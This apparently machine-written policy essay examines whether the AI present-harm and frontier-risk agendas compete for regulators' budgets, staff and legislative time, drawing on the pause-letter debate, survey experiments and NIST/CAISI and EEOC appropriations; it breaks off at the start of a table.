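# Do AI harm and frontier-risk agendas compete for regulator staff, budgets and legislative time?

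## The claim that the two agendas compete, and how to test it

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have two broad agendas. The present-harm agenda is public work on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, unfair automated decisions and privacy violations. The frontier-risk agenda is public work on severe or catastrophic risks from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Since 2023, people on each side have accused the other of taking staff, money or political attention that their own problem needed. This claim is largely factual, so budgets, headcounts and legislative records can help settle it.

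An investigator working on present harms might check a year of decisions by a company's hiring software to see whether it rejected older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. A government scientist working on frontier risk might test a new model before its release to measure how much it helps a non-expert plan a biological weapon. The two need different evidence and training, and they often work for different agencies.

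Bills divide in the same way. Fortune (2025) contrasted Texas's HB 1709, aimed largely at AI-powered discrimination, with a California bill aimed at catastrophic risks that was vetoed the previous September. The Texas bill is an automated-decision bill, which would regulate software that makes or shapes decisions about people. California's was a frontier-model bill, a type that places safety, transparency or reporting duties on the developers of the most capable models.

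Automated-decision bills often rely on disparate impact, a concept from civil-rights law. It treats a practice as discriminatory if its effects are unequal and unjustified, without requiring proof that anyone intended to discriminate. A typical case is a recruitment test that screens out far more women than men and that the employer cannot justify by the needs of the job.

The policy analyst Dean Ball's *California, Hold My Beer* (2024) overstates the liability in an early draft of the Texas bill. Ball attacked the draft for making companies liable for unequal effects alone, but the definition he quotes covers only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. He also reports that businesses would have had to write an impact assessment for each high-stakes use of AI and redo it twice a year, and that the state attorney general and a new Texas AI Council would have enforced the law. The council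 would have needed staff, including people to read the assessments it requested, so this discrimination law would have required state money. Ball likens the council to the Frontier Model Division in versions of the Californian bill, so both agendas included proposals for a new regulator.

### The competition claim

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Three days later the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply by the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that talk of powerful digital minds had overshadowed them.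 They also objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose training data and model designs and that hold builders accountable for their products' outputs.

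Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause on Training* that the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now." A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had already warned AI companies against making false claims about their products.

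In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Their editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival, "are not constructive" (quoted in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). In August the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, that effective regulation needs science about real harms such as wrongful arrests and housing discrimination.

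Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the claim in economic terms in Undark in 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. He argued that governments could in theory address both speculative risks and concrete harms, but that in practice "money and attention are finite", and putting the speculative risks first carries a significant opportunity cost. He thought the signatories had partly conceded this by using the word "priority".

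Calo also argued that AI companies gain from the switch. Fixing biased and error-prone systems takes personnel and displeases shareholders. He predicted that action on extinction risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly computer science labs, which would cost a pittance by comparison. This fits badly with his argument about budgets, because work that costs so little cannot take much money from anything else. His argument needs attention to shift instead, with politicians holding hearings on extinction, funding something small, and feeling that they have dealt with AI. That shift would show up in legislative calendars long before it showed up in appropriations, the sums a legislature grants to agencies for a fiscal year. Neither Calo nor the DAIR authors name a post, a budget line or a bill that present harms had lost. They were writing before the US or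 the UK had opened a government AI safety institute.

Later versions of the claim have clearer targets. In *Big Tech Moves Fast. DC Doesn't*, from the AI Now Institute, Myers West applied the argument to Congress, where then Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was preparing AI legislation. She argued that fear of future harms can distract lawmakers from what they could do immediately. She also criticized Schumer's effort for relying on audits, which leave under-resourced third parties to police very rich companies.

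The most testable version concerns a single agency. In March 2024 a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and AI Now wrote to the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency with no power to punish companies, and about the AI Safety Institute inside it. As Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) summarises the letter, the signatories wanted to make sure that emerging concerns did not overshadow well-known harms that "warrant continued focus and investment". They were asking NIST to prevent a loss and did not allege one. Still, the request concerns one agency with one director and one budget, and anyone can later check what happened to it. (The institute has since become the Center for AI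 Standards and Innovation, CAISI.)

By 2025 AI Now was describing a different mechanism. *The AGI Mythology* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined future system with broad human-level abilities, has gained "default priority" over other ends. It also argues that governments use AGI's apparent inevitability as an excuse not to act, and that existential-risk stories have narrowed policy debate to whether to speed up or slow down. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats the claim about attention, crediting Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff with the view that stories of AI takeover distract regulators from concentrated economic and computational power.

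If AI Now is right that AGI talk serves as an excuse not to regulate, present-harm regulation loses and frontier-risk regulation gains nothing. That would be a serious complaint about AGI talk, but it would not be displacement, which means a loss to one agenda that would not have happened without the other's gain.

### The reply that governments can do both

Price and Connelly, who have both directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also thought near and distant risks were linked, since addictive algorithms that damage mental health make every other threat harder to handle. Their main argument was that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They doubted that Nature's editors had the expertise to rule out a disastrous AI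 failure.

That is an argument about how much frontier risk deserves, not about whose resources should go to it. Much of the dispute is of this kind. Someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero will regard any public money spent on preventing it as wasted, while someone who puts it at one in ten will regard nearly any sum as too small. Both could still agree, from the same staffing records, on whether a civil-rights office lost three lawyers to a model-testing team.

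Brauner and Chan (2023), two of the volunteers behind the extinction statement, came closer to the resource question in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They traced both kinds of harm to the same two causes: developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards companies that deploy early and check little. Their example of the first cause is a health system that meant to allocate care by need but whose algorithm used past spending as a stand-in. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm allocated them too little care. An advanced system pursuing a badly specified goal would fail in the same way on a larger scale. Brauner and Chan therefore proposed remedies for both kinds of harm, including public oversight of computing power, independent audits and human control over critical decisions.

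If they are right, one auditor could serve both agendas, and the pool of auditors could cover more work than the critics fear. But Myers West called audits a weak foundation and preferred direct restrictions, such as the local bans on facial recognition. Brauner and Chan also concede that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk, and a shared cause does not qualify the investigator who examines hiring records to run a weapons test. The overlap between the two kinds of work needs to be checked agency by agency.

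In another version of the reply, a writer in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that rules against immediate harms lay the groundwork for rules on advanced AI, because legislators find it easier to amend an existing law than to write a new one. Government screening of models for present-day harms might also catch a dangerous system before release. If so, a win for one agenda makes the next win for the other easier. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, takes a middle position, treating long-term risks as serious but rejecting AGI as the sole focus.

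### The reverse complaint

People who work on catastrophic risk complain that politicians use up their limited political will on familiar harms and have none left for larger ones. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, comes closest to making this argument in *The current bottleneck is political will*, published in mid-2026. He writes that most decision-makers "are busy regulating bias and deepfakes" while companies race towards systems that outperform people in every area. He reports that child safety was the main AI risk discussed at the latest G7 summit, and that the ministers' declaration covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but not loss of control. He counts 40 sitting members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control.

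He tells readers to discount his view because he recommends more advocacy, which his organisation provides. He also says that bias and deepfakes matter, and competition is only part of his explanation. He says most of the officials he meets have never had a conversation about catastrophic risk, and he blames his own field for producing several researchers for every advocate. Officials who have never heard an argument have not rejected it in favour of a deepfake law. His count of 40 is up from a handful in early 2023. Legislators were also busy with bias and deepfakes during that period, so that work plainly did not stop the count from rising. It may have slowed the rise, but his figures cannot show whether it did.

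Some in the same camp distrust the groundwork strategy. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns advocates against giving other reasons for AI rules that they hope will later help with existential risk. The essay calls this dishonest and likely to backfire. This objection is about passing the wrong law and has little to do with competition for staff, budgets or legislative time.

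Industry lobbying complicates both complaints. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* describes the two camps attacking each other while technology companies and investors prepare to oppose any practical controls. The CeSIA essay cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, of senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023. Of 97 meetings, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. If officials' time is the scarce resource, the two agendas were competing for a small share of it.

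### Money, staff and legislative time

"Resources" covers at least three things here, and they run out in different ways.

Money is the easiest of the three to trace, because an appropriation has a size, a year and usually a purpose. The purpose matters as much as the size, because an agency generally cannot spend money granted for testing models on fraud investigations. Money is also the easiest to increase, since a legislature can vote for a larger total.

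Staff are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time for a year, so an analyst who splits her time evenly between reviewing hiring software and testing frontier models adds 0.5 FTE to each agenda. Hiring depends on money, but an agency with enough of it may still be unable to hire because of a freeze, a headcount cap or salaries too low to attract machine-learning engineers. Whether the agendas compete for people depends on whether they need the same people, and a discrimination lawyer whose post is cut can't simply move to testing models for weapons risks.

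Legislative time is harder to see. It consists of session days, committee hearings, drafting staff and leaders' willingness to call a vote. Nobody can buy more of it on the last day of a session or carry it over to the next. But pursuing both agendas does not always take twice as much time as pursuing one. Legislators can put both into a single bill, and a committee that has learned how AI systems work may get through its second AI bill faster.

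This list omits attention and political will, although most of the texts above are about them, because they leave no direct record. Opinion research can answer part of the question. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, for example, used survey experiments to test whether catastrophic warnings crowd out concern about present harms. But public worry can stay level while an agency's budget falls. If officials' attention does shift from one agenda to the other, the shift should eventually show up in money, posts or bills.

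### Four tests

Four questions, put to each resource separately, distinguish displacement from things that resemble it.

1. Do both agendas draw on one pool? They do if the same decision-maker could have given the same dollar, post or hearing to either. A state attorney general's lawyers and a national laboratory's engineers fail this test, since no one official chooses between them. NIST's work on algorithmic bias and the institute it houses are much likelier to pass.
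2. Is the pool's ceiling binding? A ceiling binds when the pool is fully used and nobody can readily enlarge it. An agency that ends the year with unspent funds or unfilled posts was short of something else, perhaps candidates or permission. A legislature that adjourns with days to spare did not drop a bill for lack of time.
3. Did one lose when the other gained? The loss and the gain have to fall in the same period and concern the same resource. A smaller share of a growing total is not a loss.
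4. Is there evidence that a decision-maker traded one for the other? This could be a reprogramming request (an agency's notice that it wants to move money between purposes), a budget document that justifies a cut by the new programme, or a committee chair who says on the record that she held back one bill to make room for another.

If the two agendas clearly do not draw on a shared pool of a resource, they do not compete for it, and the test can stop there. Slack in a shared pool weakens the claim but does not refute it, because a minister may move money even when he does not need to. The last question, whether one programme was sacrificed for the other, matters most and is the hardest to answer. Officials seldom record such trades, so finding no record is only mild evidence that none took place. The test applies in both directions, so a frontier team that lost posts to an anti-fraud drive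 would also count.

### A pool of 100

A hypothetical agency has a budget of 100 and spends 60 on present harms, 10 on frontier risk and 30 on everything else. One of four changes occurs the following year.

| | Present harms | Frontier risk | Other work | Total | Displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 | |
| Frontier risk grows at the expense of present harms | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 | Yes |
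| Frontier risk grows at the expense of other work | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | No |
| Frontier risk grows through a larger total | 60 | 20 | 30 | 110 | No |
| The total shrinks and every part shrinks with it | 48 | 8 | 24 | 80 | No |

Frontier risk doubles in three of the four variants, but only one of those increases comes out of the budget for present harms. A campaigner who looked only at the frontier line couldn't tell the three apart. Shares can mislead too. When the total rises to 110, the share for present harms falls from 60% to about 55%, though the amount stays the same. When the total falls to 80, present harms keep their 60% share but lose 12 units, the largest loss in the table. Frontier risk also loses a fifth of its budget in that variant, but an advocate for present harms who had seen a new testing unit open the year before might wrongly blame the unit for the cut.

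The "Yes" in the table depends on both its numbers and the stipulation that the 10 units moved from one agenda to the other. Let P be what present harms actually received, and P* what they would have received if frontier risk had not grown. Displacement is P* minus P. The budget records P, which is 50, but nobody can look up P* because it is hypothetical.

Suppose legislators disliked the agency's discrimination cases and had already decided to cut funding for present harms to 50, regardless of what else they funded. They then gave frontier risk an extra 10 that would otherwise have gone back to the treasury. The allocations would be 50, 20 and 30, just as in the displacement row. But present harms would have received 50 even without the frontier increase, so P* equals P and the displacement is zero. The table can also hide displacement. If legislators had first set aside the extra 10 in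 the 110 budget for present harms, then gave it to frontier risk instead, P* would be 70 and present harms would have lost 10, even though the table shows no loss.

Evidence about P* has to come from outside the final table. An agency's original request shows what it expected to do, and successive drafts of a spending bill show which line moved and when. If civil-rights offices in governments with no frontier programme took the same cut in the same year, the frontier programme probably didn't cause the cut being studied. An amendment that takes 10 from one line and adds 10 to the other, with both lines named in its text, is about the strongest evidence public records can provide.

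## Experiments on whether catastrophic warnings crowd out present concerns

The claim that the two agendas compete often rests on the premise that attention is finite. Decades before the AI dispute, sociologists and psychologists were studying how one problem crowds out another.

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas" such as the news media. Each arena has a finite "carrying capacity", such as the number of pages in a newspaper or hearing days for a parliamentary committee. They also thought that links between arenas help a problem grow, and that a problem needs sustained drama to stay on the agenda. A few problems reach "celebrity status" while most stay at the margins, according to a summary by Geels and Penna quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*.

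In this model, every problem competes with every other for attention. An extinction warning might displace a front-page story about hiring bias, but it might equally displace one about hospital waiting lists. Coverage of present AI harms could even increase if a scare about one AI risk makes editors more interested in AI generally. The model supports the premise that attention is scarce, but it doesn't predict which problem will get less of it.

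The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that as individuals grow more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, the psychologist Elke Weber uses it to explain why concern about climate change dipped after the September 11 attacks. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, she also warned that raising concern about global warming could lower concern about other risks.

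The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test the hypothesis, because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly, and answers to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

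*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found a similar split in data from the US, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. However, the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites work in which climate worry did fall during the pandemic and armed conflicts. Still, people can evidently stay worried about a problem while talking about it much less, and a survey that measures only worry would miss that drop in discussion.

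### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of whether warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments from 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

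One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

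Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They later suspected that this question mixed up probability with severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it occurred. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

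The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted P values correct for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
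| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
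| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If anything, they also made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause present harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks rose, although only the one from Study 1 is significant after adjustment.

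The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2. It narrowly misses significance and is larger than any of the rises in the table. Study 3 did not reproduce it. The coefficient and unadjusted P value from Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely among Americans. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it could not show whether the earlier fall came from the British half of the Study 2 sample.

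The article's title goes further than this. In the results section, Hoes and Gilardi write only that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, which fairly describes the table. Their evidence on the overall level of concern is stronger. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate risks well above existential ones on capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally on impact.

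Reading five headlines in one sitting also gives participants little exposure to catastrophic warnings. A minister may hear warnings about extinction from advisers and Nobel laureates for years, which no experiment of this kind can reproduce. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes described the finding modestly, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

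### An early check on laws, searches and grants

In late 2023, before these experiments, an AI governance researcher used public data to test the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, and posted the results on an effective altruism forum. The researcher disclosed being closer to people who work on extinction risk than to those who work on present harms. The analysis covered new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and foundation grants, along with a comparison with environmentalism that was largely inconclusive.

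President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, although the risk of extinction from AI had been in the news for months. Critics of AI's present harms were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before. The Ford Foundation also continued to fund the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, granting it $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after $0.57 million over five years in 2021. The foundation also gave $1.1 million over two years to DAIR, whose researchers had accused the pause letter of distracting from real harms. The author conceded that foundations can take months to approve a grant and longer to change their priorities.

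The author used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in AI extinction risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations, controlling for general interest in AI. Ten of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Greater interest in extinction risk appeared to raise interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. It appeared to lower interest in copyright, by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase. The post treats copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention, but the interval for "AI ethics", from −0.24 to −0.02, is also entirely below zero.

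The author called this weak evidence, because something outside the model could have driven several of the trends together. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly attributes the hype around AI to ChatGPT, which raised interest and investment before worry about extinction followed. If ChatGPT increased attention to nearly every AI topic at once, that general rise could hide a real loss to one of them.

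The author did count one item as some evidence of crowding out. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. This deserves more weight than the follower counts, because a summit has a fixed number of sessions, while Twitter users can follow new accounts without dropping old ones. But the organisers had chosen to focus on misuse and loss of control, and said existing international and domestic processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. The summit probably would not have happened without the worry about catastrophe, so the extinction roundtables probably did not take slots that present harms would otherwise have had.

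### Messages that compete with each other

Hoes and Gilardi let people rate every risk as highly as they liked, whereas *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made people choose between messages about different risks. It tested 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The aim was to find out which messages would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative.

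Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The six themes don't divide neatly between the two agendas, which weakens the apparent advantage for present harms. Weapons of mass destruction belong to the frontier-risk agenda, and messages about them did better than those about inequality or mental health. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, accounts for much of the low mental-health score. Job loss is partly a forecast. None of the themes was discrimination or fraud, the core work of civil-rights and consumer agencies, so the test provides little evidence of how messages about that work would fare against a warning about extinction.

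Two of the study's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Of the other two, one works for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write as people who are already alarmed about extinction and want the public to demand regulation. A Seismic survey had pointed them to jobs and relationships months before the test, so they had a conclusion to confirm. But the result is unwelcome to anyone who hoped to mobilise the public with talk of extinction.

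Trippenbach and colleagues want to use everyday concerns to build demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They expect the agendas to help each other, a version of the groundwork strategy that some safety advocates call dishonest. Their experiment measured which message people prefer, but it didn't test that expectation because it never measured whether hearing about one concern changes people's support for action on another.

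### News coverage and parliamentary debate

Studies of news coverage give little sign that catastrophic risks dominate it. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent US dailies, found that they stress everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists put more weight on tangible social harms than the academic literature does. Misinformation ranks only seventh among the risks that academic papers mention, but it gets more attention in the news. Neither result rules out displacement, since present harms might have received even more coverage without warnings of extinction.

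Parliaments are closer to the decisions at issue. For *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), Chueri and Törnberg collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches matching their search for AI and automation terms rose from 1.06% to 1.70%. Within that group, the share about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. These figures imply that speeches about AI and work grew from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to just under 0.6% in 2026, while other AI speeches grew from roughly 0.9% to 1.1%.

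Discussion of AI and work grew without shrinking the rest of the AI debate, so AI as a whole must have taken its extra share from other subjects. More than 98% of speeches were about something else, which left room for both AI agendas to grow without taking time from each other. But Chueri and Törnberg did not code speeches for existential risk, so their data can't show whether discussion of it grew, or how much it displaced discussion of discrimination and fraud.

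MPs can raise both agendas in a single debate. In the House of Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), one speaker complained about the slow response to deepfake pornography, regretted the absence of an AI bill, and called for protection from "both immediate and long-term harms". In another exchange on Parallel Parliament, an MP quoted leading scientists on extinction and loss of control, and the Labour MP Julie Minns responded by raising a different risk. These anecdotes come from debates called to discuss AI, so they don't show which subjects failed to get a debate.

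Some parliamentarians fear a trade-off. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee also accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

### From ratings to working hours

Opinion research can't settle whether officials take resources from one agenda to give to the other, because survey respondents have no fixed budget to divide. A minister with 12 hours a month for AI might split them in proportion to her concern. If she rates discrimination at 8 out of 10 and extinction at 4, they get eight hours and four. If a briefing then raises her rating for extinction to 6, discrimination gets about 6.9 hours and extinction 5.1. A survey like the one by Hoes and Gilardi would show no distraction,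 because her concern about discrimination hasn't changed.

The loss disappears if the briefing also persuades her to spend two more hours on AI. It grows if she gives most of her time to whichever worry has risen most recently, now extinction. The effect on policy therefore depends on how officials divide their time for AI and whether they can increase it, and the experiments measured neither. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) similarly says that the Zurich result weighs against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

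A study of officials' attention would have to count hours or slots instead of opinions, and could draw on ministers' diaries, committee timetables, witness lists and written questions. Some such records exist, since the lobbying watchdog was able to count European Commission meetings on AI, though it sorted them by who attended and not by which harms were discussed. Researchers would need to code the time spent on each agenda, on both together and on everything outside AI.

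Researchers would also need to estimate what officials would have done without the warnings. They could compare the weeks before and after a sudden event, such as the pause letter of March 2023, with the same weeks in committees that had no reason to react to it. A stronger design would be to send a briefing on catastrophic risk to randomly chosen legislators and count the questions they asked about discrimination and fraud over the following months. A single parliament might have too few members to reveal a small effect, so they would probably need several. They would then have to check whether any lost hours affected budgets, staffing or bills, because an official can spend less time on a programme without cutting it.

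## One US spending bill that funds both AI testing and job-discrimination enforcement

In the US federal budget, the two agendas draw on money from the same annual spending bill. The bill funds both NIST, which houses CAISI, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work.

### How Congress divides the money

Congress makes its annual appropriations in twelve bills. The House and Senate each have an appropriations committee with twelve subcommittees, one for each bill. The full committee divides the year's total among the subcommittees, and each subcommittee divides its allocation among agencies. The full committee can then amend each subcommittee's bill at a meeting called a markup. Both chambers have to pass the same text before the president can sign it.

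The allocation is a ceiling, so once a subcommittee has used all of it, it can raise one agency's budget only by cutting something else in the same bill. A member who wants more for one agency therefore usually has to name a cut to pay for it, called an offset. At the House markup for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), Republicans rejected Democratic amendments that would have "expanded taxpayer spending without offsets", according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026).

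The Commerce, Justice, Science bill funds a wide range of agencies. Besides NIST and the EEOC, they include the Census Bureau, the weather and oceans agency, the FBI, federal prisons, NASA and the National Science Foundation (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Two other agencies that work on present harms get their money outside this bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) depends on the Financial Services and General Government bill, which a separate Senate subcommittee handles (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, needs no annual appropriation because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

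| Body | Work that bears on AI | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISI | Model testing, standards and guidance | Commerce, Justice, Science bill |
| EEOC | Discrimination by hiring software | Commerce, Justice, Science bill |
| FTC | Deceptive AI products and claims | Financial Services and General Government bill |
| CFPB | Automated credit decisions | Federal Reserve |

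The EEOC and CAISI are the only pair in the table that compete directly for one subcommittee's allocation. The FTC and CAISI can compete only indirectly, when the full committee sets the twelve subcommittee allocations, and both account for tiny shares of the money it divides. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, and no subcommittee can transfer that money to CAISI.

Any trade between discrimination enforcement and model testing would have to come from members of Congress, or from the White House when it writes the president's budget request, because neither agency head controls the other's budget. Congress also limits what agency heads can do within their own budgets. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reported that the fiscal 2026 bill barred agencies from cutting more than 5% of a programme's money or staff without congressional approval.

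### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and placed it inside NIST. The institute's work was to include setting standards for authenticating AI-generated content and testing advanced models. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it in fiscal 2024. For 2025 Congress passed no new detailed spending bills and largely extended the previous year's funding.

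In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to examine foreign models for hidden flaws, and to help defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The next month, the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies.

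This resembles what the civil-rights coalition had feared in March 2024, when it asked Gina Raimondo not to let emerging concerns overshadow known harms. But the White House objected to this material on political grounds and would probably have removed it even if CAISI had never existed. Deleting passages from a guide also frees almost no money for model testing. The same reorganisation also dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name.

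NIST's budget is a better way to check whether CAISI has grown at the expense of other AI work. The table uses figures from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Obligations are the sums the agency commits to spend, including money left over from earlier years.

| NIST's AI programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $51.0m | $56.0m | $73.0m |
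| Obligations | $38.2m | $70.0m (planned) | $73.0m (planned) |
| Positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalents | 67 | 82 | 111 |
| CAISI's part of the money | not listed | $11m | $27m |

MeriTalk reported that Congress had agreed on $55 million for NIST's AI research in 2026, including up to $10 million to expand CAISI. NIST's figures are each $1 million higher. On either count, CAISI accounts for about a fifth of the AI programme, and the amount Congress set aside for it had not risen since 2024.

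In 2025 NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million it received for AI. In 2026 it planned to spend about $14 million more than its new appropriation, roughly the amount left over from 2025. Something other than the appropriation limited NIST's AI work in 2025, so a larger budget for CAISI that year would not have forced NIST to take money from its work on bias.

The 2027 request doesn't take money from the rest of the AI programme either. Funding outside CAISI would rise from about $45 million in 2026 to about $46 million in 2027, enough to cover NIST's estimate of inflation, and CAISI would get all of the growth beyond that. These budget lines don't separate work on bias from other AI work, so a shift between the two within the $46 million would not show up in them.

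### What CAISI's increase would buy

NIST asked for an extra $16.1 million and 34 new positions for CAISI. The positions count as 25 full-time equivalents in 2027 because the recruits would arrive during the year. About $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, including for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Less than a third of the increase would go to pay and benefits, and the rest to contracts, equipment and other costs. NIST expected to publish eight testing reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

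In June, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) gave slightly different figures in *NIST Budget Update*, with CAISI's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million. They appear to have measured this $17 million increase from the 2026 appropriation of $56 million. The budget submission first adds $0.9 million to that appropriation for inflation, so its increase is $16.1 million.

AI was the only research programme at NIST for which the White House proposed an increase above inflation. It proposed cutting nine others:

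| NIST research line | Proposed cut | Share of the line's budget |
|---|---|---|
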